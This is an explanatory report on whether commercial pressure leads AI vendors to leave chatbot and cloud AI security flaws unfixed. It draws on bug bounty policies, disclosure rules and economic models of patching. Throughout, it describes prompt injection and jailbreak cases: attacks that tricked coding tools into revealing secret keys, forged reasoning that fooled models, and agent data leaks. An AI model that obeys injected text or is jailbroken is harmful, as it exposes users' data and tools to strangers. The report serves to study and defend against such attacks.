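# Whether commercial pressure leads AI companies to neglect security flaws in chatbots and cloud AI products

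## What a security flaw in an AI product is and why it may stay unfixed

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone make a product break a security rule, such as who may read data or run commands. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT have such flaws, and so do the cloud AI products that businesses buy. Outside researchers find many of them and report them to the vendor, the company that makes and sells the product. Vendors fix some reported flaws within days. Others stay unfixed for months, and vendors reject some reports altogether. Critics often blame commercial pressure, arguing that companies competing for customers spend too little time and money on security. Vendors tend to answer that the flaw is minor or that nobody knows how to fix it.

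The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders can see that a flaw stays open but seldom see why. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the published reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, but they note that they could not observe internal testing, other internal safeguards or private reward programmes. Repairs are also hard to see. Cloud providers used to disclose flaws they had fixed on their own servers only if customers had to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged when the company began to publish the critical ones. But a researcher whose report a vendor refuses has every reason to write about it. The public record therefore probably makes vendors look worse at repair than they are, though it also omits any flaw that a company found itself and left unfixed.

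Neglect means leaving a known flaw open although fixing or limiting it would cost less than the expected harm to everyone affected, including customers and strangers. Suppose a repair costs $200,000, and the flaw will probably cost the vendor $50,000 and its customers $1 million. The vendor saves money by doing nothing, but this is still neglect. A vendor that cannot remove a flaw can often limit the damage, for instance by no longer letting an AI model send mail without asking. Triage means ranking reported flaws by likely harm and cost of repair, so that some wait and some never get fixed. Every software company does this, and good triage is not neglect. Neither definition depends on motive. A company can neglect a flaw because a manager wanted to launch on time or because the report went to the wrong inbox.

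### The path of a report

CERT/CC is a US centre that passes flaw reports between researchers and vendors. Its guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. The process can stall at any of these phases.

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately, often through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. The researcher then keeps quiet until the vendor has a fix or a deadline passes, often after 90 days, a custom called coordinated disclosure. A flaw that remains unfixed during that window is not a sign of neglect. Some reports never get this far. Piao and colleagues could find no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors. Many AI applications also run on another company's model, and a researcher may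 not know which company to contact.

The vendor's analysts then check that the flaw is real. This is harder with chatbots because they invent plausible text. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other people's data. It was hard to tell a real leak from an invented one, and the report had to be reopened before OpenAI accepted it, rated it P1 (the top priority on the bounty platform Bugcrowd) and paid $2,000.

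An analyst then rates the flaw's severity. The common standard, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, but vendors also use their own scales. The rating strongly affects how long a flaw waits for a fix. Microsoft, for example, promises to "always prioritize fixing important and critical severity issues" in its online services. The vendor then fixes the flaw, limits its effects, or closes the report, sometimes because the programme's rules put that kind of flaw "out of scope".

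A flaw may also get a CVE, a public catalogue number that lets customers and scanning tools track it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, give the first chance to assign a number to the body whose remit fits best, often the vendor itself. If the flaw is already public and that body declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide. A vendor may not refuse a number merely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists. But the rules also advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" defence as a flaw in itself, except where the defence is fundamentally ineffective. Much of what protects a chatbot is imperfect in this sense, so whether a way around it counts as a flaw is open to dispute.

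The last steps are publication and deployment. OpenAI, for example, reserves a CVE number privately, shares it with the researcher and later publishes it with an advisory. Not every report leads to publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers the researcher Aonan Guan's reports on three AI coding tools. An outsider could trick each tool into revealing secret keys. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them issued a CVE or a public advisory. This matters most when customers choose which version of the software to run, because the deployer (the organisation using the product) has to install the new version and may not know that it needs to.

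### Coding errors and model behaviour

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter found that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker's code run in the reader's signed-in session and read private chats. The flaw was in the web application around the model. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers reported it on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it and raised its rating to critical on 21 October and had fixed it by 26 October. The reward was $5,000. Users had nothing to install because OpenAI made the fix on its own servers. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), the researchers' own account, gives the same repair date and a P1 rating.

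Ordinary coding errors are not always fixed as quickly as eight days. On 16 December 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told OpenAI that Codex, its coding product, failed to check input properly, which could expose a customer's access to its code. OpenAI had patched the flaw by 5 February 2026, about seven weeks later (The Hacker News, 2026). Still, an engineer who sees this kind of error can usually say what a correct program would do, write it, and test that the flaw is gone.

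Prompt injection is text placed in a message, web page or file that an AI model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an old website weakness in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs that text as a command. A language model receives instructions and other text as a single stream and predicts what comes next, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

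Developers label the parts of the text a model receives by source, such as the user or a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives evidence that models rely less on these labels than on the style of the writing. Text written to sound like a trusted source had much the same internal representation in the model as text that came from that source. Attacks on leading models succeeded 60% of the time when they included forged reasoning that the models mistook for their own, and almost never without it. The degree of confusion about the source, measured before the model began its response, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

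So an engineer can block one reported attack without fixing the weakness behind it. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs, and repeats the rule that, while a model is reading text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. These limits make the system less useful. If the remaining risk is too great, David C adds, the job may not suit a language model.

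The type of flaw a company faced cannot be determined from the repair time alone. The security company Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025 about a data leak that worked through the actions of an agent, an AI model that uses tools such as mail or a browser. According to The Record, OpenAI called it fixed by early August. The coding error in Codex took about as long to fix.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

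Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, complained that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its maker has trained or set it to refuse. It is useful to distinguish the two by who is harmed. A jailbreaker typically gets a rude or forbidden answer that they asked for, in a private session. Prompt injection harms someone else, such as an employee whose assistant reads a stranger's email and then sends the stranger the employee's files.

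Vendors' rules consider whether a flaw lets an attacker harm someone else. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click. It handles harmful content separately and without severity ratings. Its Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on a few kinds of harm, including biological risk. The exception makes sense because a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would hurt many people outside the conversation.

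### Four explanations for an open flaw

Commercial pressure explains an unfixed flaw when managers know of the flaw and it is worth fixing, but they put engineers on new features or keep to a launch date instead. Piao and colleagues suggest that the missing reporting channels likely have a similar cause, because many AI vendors are young companies that "prioritize growth over security processes". They did not test this, and a young company may have nobody to read the reports. They also see a parallel with the older software industry, whose strategy the security researcher Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

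A flaw may stay unfixed because the vendor correctly judged it too minor to be worth the work. There is good reason to rank flaws, since only a small share of catalogued ones ever calls for urgent action, according to several speakers at a July 2026 forum whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published. But Chris Nims of the bank Capital One pointed out there that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. A flaw's seriousness also depends on how the product is used. In 2023 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan hid a line on a personal web page and got a chatbot to mention cows in a biography, a problem that could safely wait. Once a business connects the same model to its mail and files, an attacker could at worst do whatever direct access to those tools would allow, according to David C's analysis.

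A third possibility is that no complete remedy exists. This would explain why prompt injection persists as a class of flaw, and it should apply to rich and poor vendors alike. It explains less well why a vendor failed to limit the damage or chose to sell the product at all. In April 2023, when companies were already building language models into travel and calendar products, Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar said in MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* that there was "no silver bullet at this point". In the same article, Narayanan criticised companies for a "whack-a-mole approach" and wanted more research done in advance. But a flaw can also persist when the remedy is known. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because few websites had protected themselves, even though programmers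 knew how to solve the problem.

Flaws may also stay unfixed because a company is poorly organised, which from outside looks much the same as indifference. Reports get lost, go to the wrong team or are assigned to an analyst who cannot reproduce the flaw. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the CVE forum that finding the right engineering team for a report becomes harder as the number of reports grows. That number is growing because AI tools now find flaws easily, along with many duplicates and false alarms. GitHub at first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid for it.

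The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Which flaws get fixed | How fast | What happens at launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Those that threaten sales or reputation; repairs that would make the product less convenient wait | Slowly, until publicity or a large customer forces the matter | Managers ship on schedule with serious known flaws, over security staff's objections |
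| Low stakes | Those that do most harm, whoever suffers it | Quickly for severe flaws, slowly or never for minor ones, with or without publicity | Only minor known flaws remain open |
| No complete remedy | Coding errors and single attacks; variants of prompt injection return | Quickly for code; no lasting end to prompt injection at any vendor | Vendors restrict what the product can do and state the remaining risk, or hold it back |
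| Poor organisation | No clear pattern; similar flaws meet different fates | Erratically, with long silences and then a quick repair once the right team knows | The people who approve the launch never hear of the flaw |

Much of the evidence fits more than one row. OpenAI repaired the shared-link flaw in eight days, as we would expect from honest triage of a severe flaw with a clear remedy, but a company that cared only about its reputation would have hurried too. The cases that help distinguish between explanations are those in which a vendor knew that a flaw was serious, had an easy way to limit it, and waited until someone went public. Identifying them requires dates and, ideally, internal documents.

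Several explanations can also hold at once, and one can cause another. A company that hires salespeople faster than security analysts will handle reports of flaws in a disorganised way because of commercial pressure. Language models cannot separate instructions from data, a limitation no vendor chose, but vendors decide when to connect the models to a customer's mailbox.

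## What economic theory and the record of ordinary software predict

Software companies released products with known flaws long before chatbots existed, and economists have modelled the practice since the early 2000s. Their work helps to distinguish two practices that critics of AI companies often confuse: launching a product before it is finished, which can be good for customers, and leaving serious flaws unfixed because somebody else will bear the losses.

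### Releasing early and repairing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on patches, which repair software after its release. The model assumes that once a patch is written, the vendor can send it to any number of customers for almost nothing. If a patch costs $1 million (an invented figure), that is $100 per customer for a product with 10,000 customers and ten cents per customer for a product with 10 million. A vendor that expects its market to grow therefore gains by releasing early and paying for repairs later, when it has more customers to spread the cost over.

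A carmaker cannot fix every copy of its product with a single patch, as a software company can, because a recall means work on every car. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) concludes that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

A security flaw costs more to fix after release than before. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, cite estimates of $2,000 to $9,000 for a fix during testing and at least four to eight times as much after the product ships. At eight times $9,000, a late fix costs $72,000, which is small compared with a few weeks' sales of a successful product.

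In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A plausible explanation is that the monopolist pays the whole cost of patching while customers keep part of the benefit, so it invests too little in patching. A firm with more capacity to patch can enter the market earlier in the model, so one that underinvests in patching also enters too late.

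The 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also invests more in patching. Customers get the product sooner and better support later. Competition makes vendors hurry in this model, much as critics of AI companies say. A buggy early release is not in itself evidence of neglect, but the vendor still has to fix the bugs.

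Some vendors of ordinary software seem to have neglected fixing their products after release. Hurley (2022) reported that the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme owned by the security company Trend Micro, had shortened its disclosure deadlines over incomplete and ineffective patches. One member of the programme said companies had little interest in supporting a product after release and preferred to put their engineers on the next version. This is a complaint from one interested party, without measurements to support it, but it suggests a reason to neglect patches. Engineers who write them could be building features instead, and a company in a race may value those features very highly.

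### When other people bear the harm

An attack can hurt both customers and people who never bought the product. Telang and Wattal write a vendor's cost from a disclosed flaw as the cost of the patch plus λ (lambda) times users' losses, where λ is the share of those losses that comes back to the vendor through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. λ depends on the type of flaw, the strength of competition and how readily users hold a flaw against the vendor. The formula works equally well if we also count non-customers' losses.

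In a hypothetical case, a company is about to launch an AI assistant for business email when it learns of a flaw. Fixing the flaw first would delay the launch by four weeks, which would cost the company $40 million. If the company launches now, the flaw will cause an expected $60 million of harm to everyone affected before the fix is ready. For now, the company's $40 million loss can be treated as the full cost of the delay to society.

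| Expected harm | Share the company bears | Company's own loss from the harm | What the company does | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 20% | $12 million | Launches | Wait |
| $60 million | 80% | $48 million | Waits | Wait |
| $2 million | Any | At most $2 million | Launches | Launch |

The company that launches despite $60 million of expected harm is neglecting the flaw, even though launching is profitable and its managers may have calculated carefully. Launching with $2 million of expected harm is triage, because the company would make the same choice if it had to compensate every victim in full.

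More generally, let D be the cost of delay and H the expected harm. The company launches if its share of the harm, λH, is less than D, but waiting is better for society if H is more than D. Neglect is therefore profitable whenever the harm lies between D and D/λ. With a delay cost of $40 million, that range runs from $40 million to $200 million for a company that bears 20% of the harm, but only from $40 million to $50 million for one that bears 80%. Making companies bear more of the harm shrinks the range without forcing them to fix trivial flaws. It is quite possible that companies are right to leave most chatbot flaws alone but neglect the few that fall within this range.

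Delay may cost society less or more than the $40 million it costs the company, and the difference can change whether launching is the right choice. Suppose that $25 million of the company's $40 million is profit that would simply go to a rival selling an equally good product. Society then loses only $15 million from the delay. If the expected harm from launching is $20 million, society would be better off waiting. But commercial pressure would lead the company to launch even if it were liable for all the harm, because waiting would cost it $40 million. Customers may also lose something by waiting. If four weeks without the assistant would cost them $30 million on top of the company's $40 million, the delay would cost $70 million in total, and launching would be the right choice despite the $60 million of harm.

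Companies also have options between launching and waiting, such as launching on time with the risky feature switched off. Suppose this would cost the company $5 million in sales and reduce the expected harm from $60 million to $10 million. A company that bears 20% of the harm would do it, because its own share would fall by $10 million. If switching off the feature cost $15 million, the company would leave it on, although society as a whole would be $35 million better off with it off. So even a fairly selfish company should take cheap precautions against serious flaws. A company that doesn't probably bears almost none of the harm, has misjudged the risk, or is so badly organised that nobody compared the costs.

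### Why markets reward early release

How much of the harm a company bears can depend on who has the burden of proof. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, but spent it more effectively. Although these banking systems surely differed in other ways too, the comparison suggests that security spending is a poor measure of care, and that when companies bear the losses themselves, they look harder for protection that works.

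Anderson attributes software companies' hurry to release products to three features of information markets. A product often becomes more valuable to each user as other people adopt it, the first copy may cost millions while later copies cost very little, and customers find it expensive to switch. Together they tend to produce one dominant firm, so being early can be worth more than being secure. Anderson called Microsoft's "ship it Tuesday" strategy "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets, though cynics blamed it on a moral failing of Bill Gates.

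Security can also put off the outside developers a new platform needs. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, which Anderson attributes to the fact that mandatory controls would have made applications harder to write. The vendor attracts developers by leaving users with the costs. Vendors of AI assistants face a similar choice, because strict limits on what an assistant may do with a customer's tools make it less useful.

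Buyers could reward the more secure vendor if they knew which one it was. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist George Akerlof, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson argues that bad security products drive out good ones in the same way. A business choosing between two AI assistants has much the same problem if neither vendor publishes the flaws it has found and fixed.

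Even well-informed buyers may care little about harm to strangers. The economist Hal Varian observed that people who would happily spend $100 on protecting their own computers would hardly spend $1 to stop them being used to attack Amazon. As for vendors, Anderson told TechRadar in the interview *Security and your mother's Linux box* that "the vendors don't pay the cost of failure; we do".

AI products fit this account only in part. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when others use it, and users can easily try a rival. Serving more users also adds significant costs, since every answer uses computing power. But Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) adds two advantages that fit AI companies better. Leading online services have more user data than newcomers can match, and leaving a cloud provider that looks after a customer's data is inconvenient. A business that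 has connected an assistant to its mail, files and internal software would have to rebuild those connections with a new vendor. The reward for being early is therefore probably greater in the business market than in the consumer market, and a flaw can also do more damage in business products.

### How quickly vendors repaired ordinary software

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, examined whether vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of flaw reports, they estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment and brings the patch forward by about 35 days. The conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), had reported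 that vendors were 137% more likely to patch, a factor of about 2.4, and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

If publicity can bring a patch forward by a month, the vendor could have worked faster all along, so the lack of a remedy doesn't explain that month's delay. But attackers also learn about the flaw from the publicity, which raises the expected harm, so a vendor that cared only about its users would speed up too.

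This effect is hard to measure because people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the team's data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors in a model of 2,242 records, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch.

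That last conclusion looks mistaken. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a quicker patch, and severe flaws and open-source vendors have positive coefficients in the same results. The averaged coefficient for private reports is also positive, so on the usual reading vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner. The model also fits the data poorly, as the post acknowledges. The reanalysis therefore does not confirm the disclosure effect, and the reliability of the original estimate depends on how well the team adjusted for differences between public and private flaws.

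Other results in the 2006 version bear on the rival explanations. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, as we would expect if they rank flaws by harm. Open-source vendors were quicker than vendors of closed software, which might reflect weaker commercial pressure but might equally reflect outsiders' ability to read the code and propose repairs. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that had not come through CERT/CC. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC may have had better communication with vendors, and that its analysis of the flaws was useful to them. If they are right, part of the delay was organisational.

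Competition may speed up repairs as well as launches. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used the number of vendors affected by a shared flaw to estimate the effect of competition on patching time. They found an effect from direct rivals and also from vendors in other markets that shared the flaw. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, a workshop paper, describes a "disclosure threat" in which another affected vendor might release its patch first and reveal the flaw to attackers while everyone else's product is still vulnerable. A coding error in a single company's chatbot creates no such threat. Prompt injection affects nearly every vendor, but it does not create the threat either, because no vendor has a complete patch to release.

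How quickly vendors patch a flaw also depends on its type. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) combined data from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team and vendors' websites. They found that vendors were faster to patch flaws that mainly let an attacker read data (confidentiality) or alter it (integrity) than flaws that mainly let an attacker disable a system (availability). If AI vendors behave the same way, leaks of private chats should be among the first flaws they fix. OpenAI fixed the shared-link flaw in eight days, which is consistent with this, but a single case is weak evidence.

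Temizkan and colleagues also found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. This fits the worked example, because such pressure raises the company's share of the harm. Records of this kind cannot rule out other changes at the same time, but the result is evidence against the idea that vendors were already working as fast as they could.

Share prices give a rough idea of how much a flaw costs the vendor. Telang and Wattal collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed vendors over more than five years, from national newspapers and industry sources such as CERT. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without the news. On the day of the announcement, the average vendor lost about 0.63% of its market value, or $0.86 billion. These figures imply an average market value of roughly $137 billion,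 so very large companies must account for most of the dollar amount.

The loss was 0.8 percentage points greater when the vendor had no patch ready, and 0.75 points greater when the flaw could expose confidential information. Severe flaws caused larger losses than mild ones. Investors did not punish a vendor more for a flaw that an outsider had found than for one it had found itself.

Vendors left some flaws open even though a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars would justify almost any repair. Investors can only react to flaws they hear about, and a flaw that stays private costs shareholders nothing unless somebody exploits it. Share prices therefore gave vendors good reason to have a patch ready by the day of publication, but much less reason to repair a flaw that nobody was going to publish. Licence terms at the time limited vendors' legal liability, so most of the pressure had to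 come from reputation and lost sales, though contracts and courts may now add to it.

### Where AI products break the assumptions

Vendors in the older studies sent patches to customers, who then had to install them. A chatbot vendor changes its own servers and every user gets the repair at once, which makes it even more attractive to launch first and repair later. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares a vendor that runs the software for its customers with one whose customers run it themselves. In its model, the cloud vendor releases earlier, with more defects, patches a smaller proportion of them, and makes more profit, even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects.

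This is a reason not to read too much into the worked example, where a company that bears more of the harm behaves better. The example holds everything else fixed, but a real vendor that moves to the cloud changes its release date, costs and revenue at once. *Patching the Cloud* also finds that the number of defects left after patching may be lower than the socially efficient number, so a vendor that leaves more defects is not necessarily leaving too many. These results concern defects in general, and an outage on a vendor's own servers is likely to hurt the vendor much more directly than the theft of a customer's files.

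Fixing flaws on the server also weakens the outside pressures that seem to have worked on vendors of ordinary software. Rivals, investors and buyers may not notice a change on the vendor's servers, whereas a patch that customers install reveals that there was a flaw. But the vendor can switch off a risky feature for everyone within hours, so it has less excuse for doing nothing about a serious flaw while engineers work on a proper repair. Neither point applies fully to AI coding tools that customers install and update themselves.

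Prompt injection is a more serious problem for these economic models, because "fix later" assumes that a fix will exist. Economists had a related argument about whether fixing bugs makes ordinary software safer. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs in which a well-funded defender finds 100,000 in a year and a lone attacker finds one. The chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is only 10%. *Economics* reports that Eric Rescorla used similar reasoning to argue that frequent disclosure and patching were an unnecessary expense, unless other people were likely to rediscover the same flaws. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that the rate of newly disclosed flaws in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system, fell over six years, so at least some software does get safer as people repair it.

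Attacks on language models look more like Rescorla's case, since an engineer who blocks one wording leaves countless others. This is a reasonable argument for not chasing every reported variant, but a much weaker one for leaving the product as it is. One of Anderson's ways out of the statistical trap was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find its bugs. He doubted that platform vendors would do this, because it would make applications harder to develop. David C's advice to limit AI systems with ordinary software is the nearest equivalent, and it faces much the same commercial objection.

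The worked example also changes if no full repair is possible. Suppose four weeks of work would remove only $15 million of the $60 million in expected harm. A $40 million delay would then cost more than it saves, even for a company that bears all the harm. But the harm no longer stops after four weeks, so the company has to decide whether to restrict the feature permanently, withdraw it, or accept the losses for as long as it sells the product. Comparing a launch now with a launch next month leaves out that decision.

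Some defences also lack the fixed cost that *Sell First, Fix Later* depends on. A vendor that uses a second model to check every message for attacks pays for computing each time, so the bill grows with the number of customers. This puts the vendor closer to the position of the carmaker with a recall, with less to gain from postponing the work until its market is bigger. So a vendor that bore most of the harm should be more cautious about launching a product vulnerable to prompt injection than one with ordinary bugs.

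Finally, the assumption of one release followed by repairs does not fit companies that replace their models and add new tools several times a year. A four-week delay takes up more of a product's life if its successor is due in three months. A patch may also be worth less, because the next model will behave differently and engineers will have to test it all over again. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of harm a month and costs $5 million to repair (both invented figures). If the next model will remove the flaw in three months anyway, waiting makes sense, because the $3 million of harm is less than the cost of the repair. But if the next model has the same flaw, waiting again will look just as sensible. After four such models, the flaw will have done $12 million of harm while the company saved $5 million.

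## Which flaws companies say they will fix

Outsiders cannot see how a company's analysts rank flaws, but many companies publish their bug bounty rules. Managers write these rules before a particular report arrives, so the rules are harder to tailor to one embarrassing case. But they only cover which flaws a company will look at or pay for. The company may fix a flaw that it refuses to pay for, or pay for a report and leave the flaw unfixed.

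### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists that the market research company Gartner publishes in nine AI-related categories. After merging products from the same company, they had 264 vendors. They left out consultancies and companies that had only installed a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and the standard file in which a website can list its security contact, then checked the company's own site. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 vendors. They found no public channel for the other 96 (36%).

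Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers first sorted the same 100 units independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then sorted the rest.

The missing reporting channels are not strong evidence of commercial pressure, because the companies that make AI models probably compete hardest for customers, yet only 8% of them lacked a channel, against 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. Companies' size and experience may explain more of the difference than competition does. Piao and colleagues also suggest that data science products may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

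The study divides the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors tell researchers, in varying detail, how to report AI flaws. The 115 silent vendors accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. The study classes the remaining 103 as restrictive, but 96 of them have no reporting channel at all. Only seven, about 4% of the vendors with a policy or contact, explicitly refuse reports about AI. These include Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which described its exclusion as temporary.

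Policies differ much more over particular kinds of flaw. These are some of the study's counts of how often a policy accepted or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without permission (authorisation) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the vendor's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
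| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors clearly prefer to define a flaw by the security rule it breaks, though the numbers are small and come only from vendors that wrote about AI. For example, every vendor that mentioned flaws letting one customer read another's data wanted them reported, whatever the cause.

Model extraction is the one flaw in the table that mainly hurts the vendor. Google (2023) said it gives high priority to protecting its models because they contain valuable intellectual property. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical, the same rating it gives a prompt injection that takes another user's data without that user clicking anything. A company that cared only about its own losses would also give model theft high priority, but vendors were just as consistent about data access and authorisation, where customers bear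 much of the harm.

The vendors' reasons for excluding flaws also bear on the rival explanations. Eight vendors said that a flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the flaw reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two argued that patching was impossible. Vendors mostly justify their exclusions by low stakes, even though language models are better known for having flaws that can't be completely fixed.

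Reward prices do not suggest that vendors generally treat AI flaws as less important than ordinary ones. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them used the same prices as for ordinary flaws. Of the 13 that set separate prices, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of comparable severity and four paid less, perhaps because the vendors thought AI flaws less harmful or easier to find. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

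### The case for letting chatbot flaws wait

Two Google employees, Brown and Jaycox (2024), explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* why a company might refuse to pay for jailbreaks. Their first point is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Someone who gets a chatbot to tell an offensive joke hasn't caused anyone to lose data or money.

The information in a harmful chatbot answer is often available elsewhere, in which case blocking the answer takes almost nothing away from a person with bad intentions. Google's 2023 rules excluded harmful answers that were already available online. OpenAI (2026) took the same view when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty, which covers AI misuse that does not count as an ordinary security flaw. The programme excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

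Analysts' time is also limited, and chatbot reports take up a lot of it. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who try to reproduce a reported fault and cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, an analyst who tries a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the fault.

The queue of reports has grown since then. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Analysts who review reports of offensive jokes have less time to investigate leaks of private mail.

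Finally, no single fix exists for jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox write that a model may have infinitely many and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters to a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI similarly said that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

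Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a broader distinction between security flaws, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of what makes a feature useful. Google usually responds to an abuse risk by keeping the feature and making it harder to exploit at scale. For jailbreaks, that means better training and general filters, which help against many attacks at once, rather than a separate fix for each report.

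This is a strong argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking one prompt that produces a rude joke would take $10,000 of engineers' time, that the joke does $100 of harm, and that fifty other prompts would still produce it. The repair would waste money even if the company had to pay for all the harm. Leaving the flaw open is triage, and a company under no commercial pressure would do it too. A company can leave such flaws open and still work on jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox say Google constantly works on better mitigations, and Anthropic, which excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, gives researchers an address for reporting them.

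### When the harm leaves the session

The argument is strongest for a chatbot that can only talk. Once an assistant reads other people's text and acts through tools, an attacker can affect someone else's session. Google and OpenAI recognise this in their rules. Google accepts reports of prompt injections that invisibly change a victim's account or affect tools whose answers are used to make decisions about victims. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks in which a stranger's text takes control of a victim's agent.

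Some companies also pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help a user hurt many people. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on a wide range of questions. In July OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and later up to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*), for universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new one that reveals detailed information about biological threats.

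These programmes also weaken the claim that jailbreaks are too numerous and too similar to reward. Anthropic gives accepted participants a fixed set of harmful questions and grades how detailed and accurate the answers are, so it can compare one jailbreak with another. A company that wants to measure the harm of a jailbreak can evidently do so for the subjects it cares about most, although grading every subject this way would be expensive, and grading rude jokes would make no sense.

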